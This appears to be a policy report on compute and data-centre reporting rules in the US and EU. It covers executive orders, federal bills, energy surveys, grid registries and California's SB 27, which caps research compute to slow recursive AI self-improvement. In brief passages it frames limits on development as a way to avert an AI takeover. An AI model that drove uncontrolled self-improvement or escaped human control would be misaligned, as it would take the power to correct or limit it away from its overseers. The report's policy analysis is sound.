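The bill's penalties are far heavier than those in the survey regulations. The office would have to fine anyone who failed to comply up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the law. The bill's weak point is checking, because it allows the office to develop ways of verifying that developers follow its cybersecurity standards but has no equivalent provision for data-centre reports. The fines might persuade an owner to report a site, but only if the owner thought it would otherwise be found.

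Most of the bill concerns models. Developers would have to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and submit the results before releasing it. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. No clause connects these powers to the list of data centres or specifies what the office should do with the list.

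Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and his term ended at the same time. The bill lapsed with the Congress, so another supporter would have to reintroduce it. It is unclear whether any of the four co-sponsors, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, has done so.

### Checking the customers of infrastructure providers

A list of owners leaves out the companies that rent computing capacity. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover some of them through know-your-customer rules. These rules applied only to foreign customers and had a different legal basis, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015.

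The order told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American infrastructure providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own test, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster meeting the order's capacity and networking conditions. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to require the same reports from foreign resellers of their services and stop supplying any that did not report.

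The other requirements covered identity checks by these resellers. They would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the IP addresses used to access the account and the date and time of each use. The Secretary could exempt resellers, for instance if they followed good security practice. These records cover accounts rather than facilities, but they could show who was using the computing at a site whose owner was already on a list.

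By the end of January 2024, Commerce had proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government about foreign developers that used their servers to train AI, Mobile World Live reported. Commerce does not appear to have made the rule final, and Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to write it. The revocation did not cancel the earlier orders on malicious cyber activity, including Executive Order 13984, which already dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A later administration might therefore be able to revive customer checks without reviving the cluster reports.

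S.5616 would have put customer checks into a statute and extended them to companies that sell advanced chips. Sellers and infrastructure providers would have to collect and keep records of a foreign customer's name, internet address, the place where the customer would use the product, and any beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company). They would report to the new office on how they were following the standards. The standards would require them to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security, but not to hand over a full customer list.

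Recording the place of use is a valuable addition because it could reveal a large group of chips whose owner had not reported a data centre, but the bill requires this only for foreign customers. A company organised under American law counts as a U.S. person even if foreigners own it, so a foreign group could buy chips through an American subsidiary and avoid the checks on beneficial ownership. Neither text would have produced a customer record for OpenAI at Abilene, since OpenAI and Oracle are both American. Heim and colleagues' proposal to include domestic customers would close that gap.

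### What Congress was considering in 2026

Two prominent bills on frontier AI reached Congress in July 2026, and both regulate models rather than facilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and report safety incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety measures.

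H.R. 9925 uses compute mainly as a threshold, again set at 10²⁶ operations, which the Commerce Department could change. To tell whether the law applied, a developer would need to know how much computation a model had used, but none of the provisions Restrepo lists requires the developer to report where the computation took place or who owned the chips.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061) would select models by capability rather than by a compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It would cover models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. Companies would have to give the National Security Agency access to such a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency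 could suggest improvements but could not block the release.

S.5061 would create a public registry of frontier models, not of computing facilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run it, and a company would have to register each frontier model before putting it on the market. A company that failed to give the National Security Agency access could, after a warning and seven days to comply, face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. A company could own the largest cluster in the country and have no duty under this bill until it was ready to release a model, which is too late to provide the early warning that supporters of facility lists want.

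Another bill in Warner's package, S.5054, would require data centres to report whether or not they run AI, but mainly on energy and water. California's SB 27 would cover how developers divide their compute, without listing sites. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, but that Congress might take up the same issues in 2027. The texts from 2023 and 2024 provide more material for drafting a federal list of AI facilities.

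| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) | S.5616 (2024) | H.R. 9925 and S.5061 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | U.S. persons who acquire or develop a large cluster or carry out a very large training run | Owner of a covered data centre | Companies that develop or supply frontier models |
| Threshold | 10²⁰ operations per second and over 100 Gbit/s, in one data centre | Above 10²⁰ operations per second and 300 Gbit/s, or a training run above 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second in one place | H.R. 9925: 10²⁶ operations in training. S.5061: dangerous capabilities |
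| Facts about the facility | Existence, location, total computing power | None in the listed topics, but the Bureau could ask | Location and owner's name | None in the main provisions |
| Timing | No schedule for cluster reports | Every quarter, with plans for six months; 30 days to answer questions | Left to regulations | S.5061: access 21 days before release |
| Confidentiality | Defense Production Act secrecy | Defense Production Act secrecy | Procedures for the new office to write | H.R. 9925: public safety frameworks. S.5061: public registry of models |
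| Penalty | Through the survey regulations: up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | The same, for wilful failure to answer | Up to $1 million a day | S.5061: at least $100,000 a day |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Not adopted as of July 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Introduced in July 2026 |

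## The case for reporting energy, water and grid effects

Energy agencies and grid operators are building the kind of data-centre lists that AI policy has so far failed to produce in the United States. They want to know how much electricity each large site will use, who should pay for the equipment that supplies it, and what happens to the grid if it suddenly disconnects. These questions apply whether or not the site could train a leading AI model.

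### Electricity bills and blackouts

Utilities decide whether to build expensive new equipment partly by looking at data-centre owners' forecasts of their power needs. They recover the cost through their rates, so if a data centre needs less power than its owner predicted, households may pay for capacity that nobody uses. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, raised this concern in a letter dated 25 March 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, to require annual reports from data centres and other large electricity users.

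The senators also wanted to hold seven technology companies to a pledge they had signed with the Trump administration earlier that month. The companies had promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they needed and to pay for the grid upgrades they caused. To check this, the senators asked in their letter for each large user's hourly, yearly and peak consumption, the price it paid, its deposits, and the cost of any upgrades and who paid for them. They also asked how much energy AI servers used compared with ordinary cloud computing, and recommended that EIA publish the information.

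EIA would not need a new law for this. According to the letter, a 1974 act already lets the agency demand information from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's June 2026 paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces that authority to the 1973 oil embargo, when the government relied on voluntary reports from energy companies and could not tell how bad the shortage was. Congress responded by creating agencies to collect the figures. Maksimov thinks data centres have put the country in a similar position.

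Companies publish little about their data centres' electricity use. Of thirteen large AI data-centre operators examined in a 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' consumption separately from the rest of the company's. Operators do tell the utility the highest demand they expect from a new site, but this does not show how demand will vary from second to second or season to season.

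Such variation can cause blackouts. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations triggered protective equipment at 60 data centres, which switched to their own generators at the same time. Demand fell so suddenly that grid operators had to cut power-plant output to prevent wider outages. Engineers simulate events like this before they connect a new site, for which they need to know its protection settings and how its equipment responds to disturbances. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert about computing loads. It first urged the collection of detailed information about them.

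An annual survey is useful for forecasts and arguments about bills, but it would not have helped much in Virginia, because preventing outages takes engineering data about each site. Maksimov therefore asks for both a mandatory EIA survey and a rule from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) requiring large users to register with NERC and follow its standards.

Maksimov also proposes that AI data centres report training and inference separately. During training, a site's power demand can jump or drop in under a second as the chips alternate between computing and saving progress. Inference draws less power and is steadier, though it rises and falls with users' daily habits. With separate figures, grid operators could hold suitable reserves and researchers could see where to save energy.

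Asking data centres to report the energy used for training separately from other uses is reasonable, but the grid argument for it is weaker than it looks. A grid operator needs to know how fast demand changes, and a recorder at the site would show that without anyone having to decide which jobs count as training. Separate figures would be more useful for long-term forecasts. Of the proposals for reporting energy, water and grid effects, this one also comes closest to what an AI regulator would want to know.

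### The federal survey

EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies on the day of the senators' letter. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It planned web questionnaires for the first two regions and interviews in the third. It asked each company about at least one of its data centres in the region, so a company with a dozen sites could take part by describing only one.

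The pilots were voluntary because EIA ran them under a general approval that allows only voluntary questions, as EIA (2026) explained in its reply to Warren on 9 April. The topics were:

- energy sources, including generators on the site;
- annual electricity consumption;
- the type of data centre, its age and its floor area;
- servers and cooling systems;
- power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses.

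EIA asked each site only some of these questions, to limit the work for companies. Neither its announcement nor its reply lists electricity prices, deposits or the cost of grid upgrades, although the senators had asked for all three.

EIA wanted answers to the first pilots by May and planned a second round in at least three more states. It planned to complete both rounds by the end of September and then develop a mandatory national survey. Warren's office announced this plan under the title *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), which was premature because the mandatory survey had yet to be developed. EIA does not appear to have published any results or a response rate, so it is hard to say how willing companies were to answer.

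On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, an annual questionnaire for every data centre whose computing equipment is designed for at least 1 megawatt. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that the definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the official notice neither lists the questions nor specifies whether answering would be mandatory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and EIA wants to run the survey later that year.

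EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, at a total cost of about $1.16 million. Each respondent would spend less than nine hours and about $830, compared with around 330 hours per company for the AI reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Energy figures take little time or money to report because operators already have meters and bills.

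EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. Confidentiality should encourage companies to answer honestly, and national totals are enough for many forecasts. But the totals do little for the senators' other aim, because nobody can tell from them whether a particular company has kept its pledge. Warren and Hawley wanted the information made public, and EIA's proposal would keep the most useful part, the company-level answers, confidential.

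### Grid operators' registries

Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad energy law, on 1 December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, writes that it could change how data centres negotiate with utilities and supply their own power. According to 商傳媒, the act requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, which distribution utilities already file every year to report their sales and prices. Utilities, rather than data-centre operators, would therefore probably have to report these loads, and EIA could compare their figures with the answers to its own survey.

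Registration with grid bodies is moving faster than the statistics. In July, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, proposed a registry of large users whose power it could cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The same month, FERC set a short timetable for addressing data centres' risks to grid reliability and pressed PJM to act more urgently (Marshall and Tamborrino, 2026, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*). FERC has since approved a requirement for utilities to report any customer using 50 megawatts or more to a large-load registry, which covers PJM's system.

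NERC is further behind. When Maksimov wrote, it did not require owners of large loads to register with it. By early December it had sent FERC a proposed reliability standard for computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. The standard would cover the largest AI sites if they take their power from the grid.

These registries have a practical advantage over a survey because the utility does the reporting. An owner can ignore a questionnaire but would struggle to hide a 50-megawatt load from the utility supplying it. Owners may still dislike being listed, since under PJM's July plan a listed site could lose power in a shortage. A purely statistical survey doesn't give them that reason to avoid being counted.

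Grid operators also want to track sites that do not exist yet. A planned data centre may open late, shrink or never open, and someone still has to pay for the power plants started to supply it. In a filing to FERC in October, the Energy Department argued that continuous tracking of projects would help assign those costs to the customers responsible (Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). As part of an audit for Governor Greg Abbott, Texas's main grid operator, ERCOT, is checking whether large data centres that want a connection are ready to build, and has sent out a survey on their effects on communities (Weber (2026), *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). Tracking planned sites could give an AI regulator notice of a very large one well before it opened, which S.5616 would not have done.

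### Bills in Congress

Several bills would go beyond what EIA and the grid operators are doing, mainly by adding water reporting and making more of the information public. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S.4213) on the day of Warren and Hawley's letter. Under it, operators would report to their state, or to federal agencies if the state had no programme. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, apparently S.5054, is more detailed. In the House, Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). The Barragán–Beyer bill, H.R. 9183, covers environmental reporting, and Senator Ed Markey has introduced a Senate version.

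| Bill | Sites covered | Main information | Who would see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.4213 (Durbin) | Peak demand of 25 MW or more | Monthly energy and water use, on-site power, projections for five years | State or federal agencies; local governments on request; the public sees regional totals | $20,000 a day for negligent violations of the federal duty |
| Warner | Power demand of 25 MW or more | The same monthly figures, plus peak demand, power contracts, backup generators and emissions | The public, site by site | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence, $100,000 if knowing |
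| Vindman | Large existing and proposed sites | Owner, energy, water, costs that could reach other customers | The public | Up to $1 million a day |
| H.R. 9183 (Barragán–Beyer) | AI sites above 50 MW | "Full range of environmental impacts" | The public, except confidential business information | No amount set; possible once a report is six months late |

Neighbours would gain most from Warner's and Vindman's bills. Local officials often sign non-disclosure agreements with data-centre developers, so residents may not learn how much water a site will take until it is running. Warner's bill would make such agreements unenforceable against the required disclosures and require operators to submit estimates 180 days before a site opened. That may be too late to stop a project, but it would give a water authority some time to prepare. Vindman's bill would make companies disclose whether they had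 signed such agreements with public officials, and whether a site was within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, national park or home.

Warner's bill also has the best way of checking reports. Federal agencies, or a state that runs its own programme, could ask the electric utility or water authority for the same information and compare it with what the data centre reported. The bill exempts data centres that the federal government owns and runs for its own use, and lets the White House budget office decide what sites with both federal and private customers must disclose.

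Another part of the bill addresses AI more directly. It would deny a tax break to data centres that contain at least one GPU and use at least 20 per cent of the site for AI, unless they met a high environmental standard. Applying this rule would require working out each site's AI share, but the disclosure part of the bill does not require its disclosure, which looks like a missed opportunity.

H.R. 9183 is the only one of the four with a reporting duty specific to AI sites. Filing a report would identify a site as an AI data centre, even though the report would be about pollution and resources. The bill's enforcement is weak, because the Environmental Protection Agency would first seek corrective action and could impose a penalty only after the report was six months overdue.

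None of the four has become law. Broadband Breakfast expects mandatory reporting to get more attention once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Protecting ratepayers already has broad support. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking states to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. The bill then stalled in the Senate, so that support does not guarantee that a reporting bill will pass.

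### The European scheme

Unlike the American proposals, Europe's reporting duty is already in force. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators must report each year on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI, Climate, and Regulation* that the reports include energy and water use, power utilisation, temperature settings, reused waste heat and renewable energy. Operators submit the reports to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme.

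The European Commission uses these reports to calculate four indicators, which it publishes as aggregates: PUE, water use relative to computing energy, the share of energy reused, and the share from renewable sources. The directive also requires operators to make information about their own sites public, so a resident may be able to find figures that are confidential in the database.

The scheme's rules for measuring electricity do not separate AI from other computing. Operators normally measure computing energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the backup system that keeps servers running if the grid fails. An expert study for the Commission rejected measuring at the servers themselves because colocation operators often have no access to their customers' machines. Measuring at the backup system is practical and shows how much energy goes to cooling, but it gives one figure for all the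 equipment the system supplies, whether that is a training cluster or a bank's payment servers.

Germany's 2023 law goes further, lowering the reporting threshold to 300 kilowatts and setting binding targets, including fully renewable electricity from January 2027. It also requires data-centre operators to tell their customers every year how much energy those customers used. This last rule deserves an AI regulator's attention because it is about as close as energy law comes to recording who uses the computing at a site. Under it, a colocation operator must keep a yearly energy figure for each customer, although it gives that figure to the customer rather than the government.

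In June 2026 the Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), mainly to get more data centres built. The Act aims to triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to reduce dependence on three non-European companies that control over 70 per cent of its cloud market. According to the Commission's explanation of the proposal, the Energy Efficiency Directive's rating scheme, which uses existing energy reports, would determine which data centres count as sustainable. These reports could therefore affect more than a company's reputation.

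The proposal also says that developers and grid planners should exchange information early enough to connect new sites on time. It would draw on a yearly EU monitoring exercise, which has no target for measuring the growth of computing capacity or data centres. An AI regulator would be interested in a count of capacity across the Union, but the count's stated purpose is to find out whether Europe is building enough, not who could train a frontier model.

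### How full the registries are likely to be

Evidence from Texas suggests that companies often ignore requests for information. When a state agency asked data-centre companies how much water they used, fewer than a third responded (Martinez, 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*), so an official relying on the answers would have known nothing about most of the companies. This response rate is poor evidence of how companies would respond to a mandatory registry, particularly one with fines, because they may have felt free to ignore the survey.

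A regulator can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many facilities should have reported. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), which covered a pilot study of 50 data-centre buildings, concluded that reliable statistics would require industry cooperation and a good list of the buildings to survey. Such a list would be something like a registry. The number of responses can now be compared with EIA's estimate of 1,400 respondents for 2027, although an operator missing from EIA's list would not be counted as failing to respond.

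The European figures have the same limitation. The Union's average PUE can look reasonable even if many operators have not reported, and aggregate figures do not show which sites are missing. The low reporting threshold makes missing sites harder to identify, since a national authority has to track many small computer rooms as well as a few very large campuses. For a registry of frontier AI sites, the response rate among the largest facilities matters far more than the overall rate.

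Fines should help, but the amounts differ enormously. Durbin's $20,000 a day comes to $7.3 million a year, a small sum for the owner of a site that cost billions. Spending a few hours on the form would still be cheaper for an owner with nothing to hide, but one who wanted to keep a site secret might pay the fine instead. Vindman's maximum of $1 million a day would be a much stronger deterrent.

### What an AI regulator could take from them

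Most energy registries would cover the sites an AI regulator cares about most, because those sites use a lot of power. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, a cluster with the 10²⁰ operations per second named in the American AI drafts would need about 40 megawatts for computing equipment alone. A 25-megawatt reporting threshold would include that cluster, but a 50-megawatt threshold might miss it. EIA's 1-megawatt threshold would also include it, along with hundreds of sites that have no relevance to frontier AI.

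The information about each site would be less useful. If Warner's bill applied to Abilene, Crusoe, as operator, would report monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, power contracts and backup generators. Officials would learn when the site began operating and how quickly it was growing. The required information would not show that Oracle owned the chips, that OpenAI used them, or that a training run had started. Nor would Warner's bill require Crusoe to name the owner of the buildings, though Vindman's bill would.

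An AI regulator might also be unable to get some of this information. The 2018 statistics law that protects answers to EIA's survey generally limits their use to statistical purposes, so EIA probably could not give the site files to an agency that licensed or inspected AI developers. Grid operators' lists might be hard to get because they exist to keep the power supply reliable and may contain sensitive details about protective equipment. The regulator would need either its own legal right to the information or a public source such as the site-by-site reports in Warner's bill.

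Maksimov's split between training and inference would add the most valuable missing fact, but a regulator could not use it to monitor individual companies. To reassure operators, Maksimov suggests that EIA anonymise and combine the data before publishing it. Outsiders would then learn how much electricity the country uses to train AI models, but not which companies were training them or where.

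## The case for tying reports to limits on AI development

Some supporters of reporting think a list of AI data centres changes little by itself, because a government could have a complete list and still have no power over what happens inside the centres. They want the law to limit how fast companies develop more capable AI, and they value compute reports mainly because nobody could enforce such a limit without them.

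The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has made the most detailed case for tying reports to limits on AI development. Lifland and colleagues at the project support California's SB 27, which combines monthly reports with limits, but they think that, apart from helping to check compliance with the limits, the reports account for a small part of the bill's effect.

Supporters of tying reports to limits worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. AI companies already use their own models for research, so each new model can speed up work on the next. Requiring companies to list their data-centre sites would not slow this process.

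### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for American support for international work on technical and policy tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate limit. The letter does not mention compute reports, although these are an obvious candidate for one of the tools.

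Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. One speed limit would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

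None of Amodei's five elements is a duty to report compute. His embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could probably find out how a company divides its chips, but that is different from requiring the company to report this to a government.

Dean and Larsen explain why nearly any plan of this kind would benefit from compute reports anyway. A rule can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as chips or researchers' labour, or by requiring safeguards that make those inputs less productive. In either case, a company could obey the rule on some of its chips and hide or misreport what it did with the rest. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, it could use a new model for research in a cluster the evaluators didn't know about.

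They would therefore start with disclosures, checked by an outside auditor, before any limit exists. Competitors could then believe a company that said it was slowing down voluntarily, and a later law could rely on a reporting system that companies had already tested. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks. In their illustration of what a limit would do, work that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company's chips stay busy and earn more revenue, which makes the limit easier to accept than switching them off.

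They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

### What SB 27 would require

Senator Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would turn much of this into law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

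The limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this is a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker said this would cover the five labs moving fastest, but it doesn't name them. The spending test is the main reason the number is so small, since 10²⁵ operations is no longer very much. At 50 per cent utilisation, the Abilene site could perform that many in under three hours. Crusoe, which trains no frontier models, would have no duties under these provisions, however large its sites.

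Covered developers would publish what the bill calls frontier visibility reports. These would give the split of compute between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, describe what the company's frontier models can do, and include the results of employee surveys, including how much AI helps staff with their work. The surveys are a sensible addition because the share of compute used for research does not show how productive the research is.

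The first limit caps the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period that restarts whenever the developer changes a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer may continue to train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

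The two limits are meant to work at different times. A cap slows research immediately because companies have fewer chips for experiments. A waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research, when a company with a much better model could make rapid progress even on a small share of its chips. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, but would ideally use both.

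California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, it could also restrict the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make certain findings and consider less burdensome options. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on model capabilities. The office would have three new monthly reports from each company at each review, which gives SB 27's reports a clearer purpose than the list of sites in S.5616.

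| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Cap on research compute; waiting period for internal use |
| July 2027 | Emergency office's additional powers |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports |

The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the waiting period, so nobody can say how much it would slow development. Amodei's two or three months would be a modest delay, whereas Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies should do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

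Another weakness of a percentage cap, whatever the percentage, is that a developer can use more chips for research by enlarging its fleet. A developer with a million chips and a 15 per cent cap could use 150,000 for research. If it doubled its fleet, it could use 300,000, as long as it found enough other work for the remaining chips. A company with many paying customers would find that easy, but one with few would have to leave chips idle or sell the computing power to somebody else. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as a fraction of compute.

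Mowshowitz endorses the bill anyway. He says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk is worth taking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, argued that competition stops companies from voluntarily adopting even basic safety practices (White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

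### What its supporters would change

Some of the most useful criticism of SB 27 comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants it to pass. Lifland and colleagues' main objections are that companies could avoid both limits by doing their research with smaller models, and that the slowdown could be too small and come too late.

The first objection is that models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations are exempt from the waiting period. Leading developers train much larger models, but training methods improve quickly, so a small model trained today may be better than a large one from several months ago. If the waiting period were six months, a developer could not use its newest large model for research, but it could train a new model just below the threshold and use that immediately. The waiting period would achieve little if this small model was better than the developer's six-month-old large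 one. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably already improving fast enough for this to happen.

The exemption might also weaken the cap, if research that used only small models did not count towards it. It could let a company escape the limits altogether, because the $1 billion test counts only spending on models above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. A rule based on what a model can do would close this gap more reliably than a lower threshold, which better algorithms would eventually make obsolete too. But somebody would have to test every model that a company used for research.

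Their second objection is about timing. One of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts his median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers at May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. These forecasters take very fast progress seriously, and the case for SB 27 does not depend on their dates being exactly right. Even without the forecasts, April looks optimistic as a start date for the limits, because the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, leaving less than three months to fill in the missing numbers and pass the bill. California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent.

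Congress could also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it yet.

For a reporting law, the delay in verification is more serious than either of these objections, although Lifland and colleagues list it as a secondary concern. Independent evaluators would not have to check the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit them in the meantime. Companies have little reason to lie about how they divide their compute before the cap, but once it begins, an honest report could force them to stop profitable research. It would make more sense to start verification before the cap, or at least at the same time. That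 may be hard to do by April, and Becker has said that the cost of independent evaluation is still being worked out.

Unverified reports would still have some value. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who must sign a public disclosure will order careful internal checks, because they will not want to learn later that they signed something false. These checks should catch mistakes and perhaps some concealment by junior staff. They would not stop a chief executive who intends to deceive, a risk Dean and Larsen acknowledge.

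Fines would add some deterrence. Under SB 27, a court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million a day or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each violation. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, which would hurt a company that had only just passed the $1 billion test but might look like an acceptable cost to a much larger one. Deterring the biggest developers would therefore depend on the percentage, which the bill leaves blank. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties.

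Lifland and colleagues also point to outsourcing. A start-up could rent a leading developer's newest model and use it for AI research, without any waiting period and without adding to the developer's research share. If the results reached the developer, it would have gained research it was not allowed to do itself, and its own report could leave this out and still be accurate.

### How the counting method changes the research share

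SB 27 lets each developer decide how to count operations, so the same company can be over or under the cap depending on the method it chooses. For example, a hypothetical developer might use 60,000 older chips for research and 40,000 newer ones to serve customers, running all of them for the whole month.

An older chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8 bits, the lowest precision it supports. A newer chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits and 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. Research achieves 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, but serving customers achieves only 15 per cent because the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory.

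| What the developer counts | Research (10²⁰ operations per second) | Serving customers (10²⁰ operations per second) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the chips actually perform | 0.24 | 0.15 | 62% |
| Peak operations at 16 bits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Peak operations at each chip's lowest precision | 1.2 | 4.0 | 23% |

If the cap were 25 per cent, this developer would comply under the last method and break the law under the other two. All three methods are defensible, so a court would struggle to rule that the lowest figure was false.

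The developer could also reduce its reported share by moving jobs between chips. If its research runs at 16 bits, 2,500 older chips can do as much as 1,000 newer ones, but under the last method they count as half as many operations. Moving the research to the older chips would therefore halve the reported figure without slowing the work down. Lifland and colleagues consider this a loophole, and also unfair, because a developer with only one type of chip could not do it.

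The most direct remedy is for the regulator to choose one method for every company. Dean and Larsen propose that companies convert all their chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios so that outsiders can recalculate the shares. No single ratio will suit every task. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips for inference by their memory and the connections between them as well as by operations per second, so a ratio based on operations alone could misstate how much inference a chip can provide to customers. For a cap, requiring every company to use the same rough ratio is still better than letting each choose a more accurate one.

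Whether total compute should include idle chips is also open to argument. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of all compute, and 7 per cent is idle. Leaving out the idle chips would raise the research share to 69 per cent, so a company that wanted to report a lower share would include them.

A common unit also doesn't settle which jobs count as research. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of research that improves capabilities, and they propose that companies also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work they classify as not improving capabilities. Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested a way around part of the problem. Companies would have to spend at least, say, 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety work, and publish the code and results of the safety work, with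 limited exceptions. An auditor would not have to judge whether a safety project secretly improved capabilities, because competitors would benefit from anything it produced. This would leave at most 5 per cent for all other work, which is much stricter than the 15 per cent cap.

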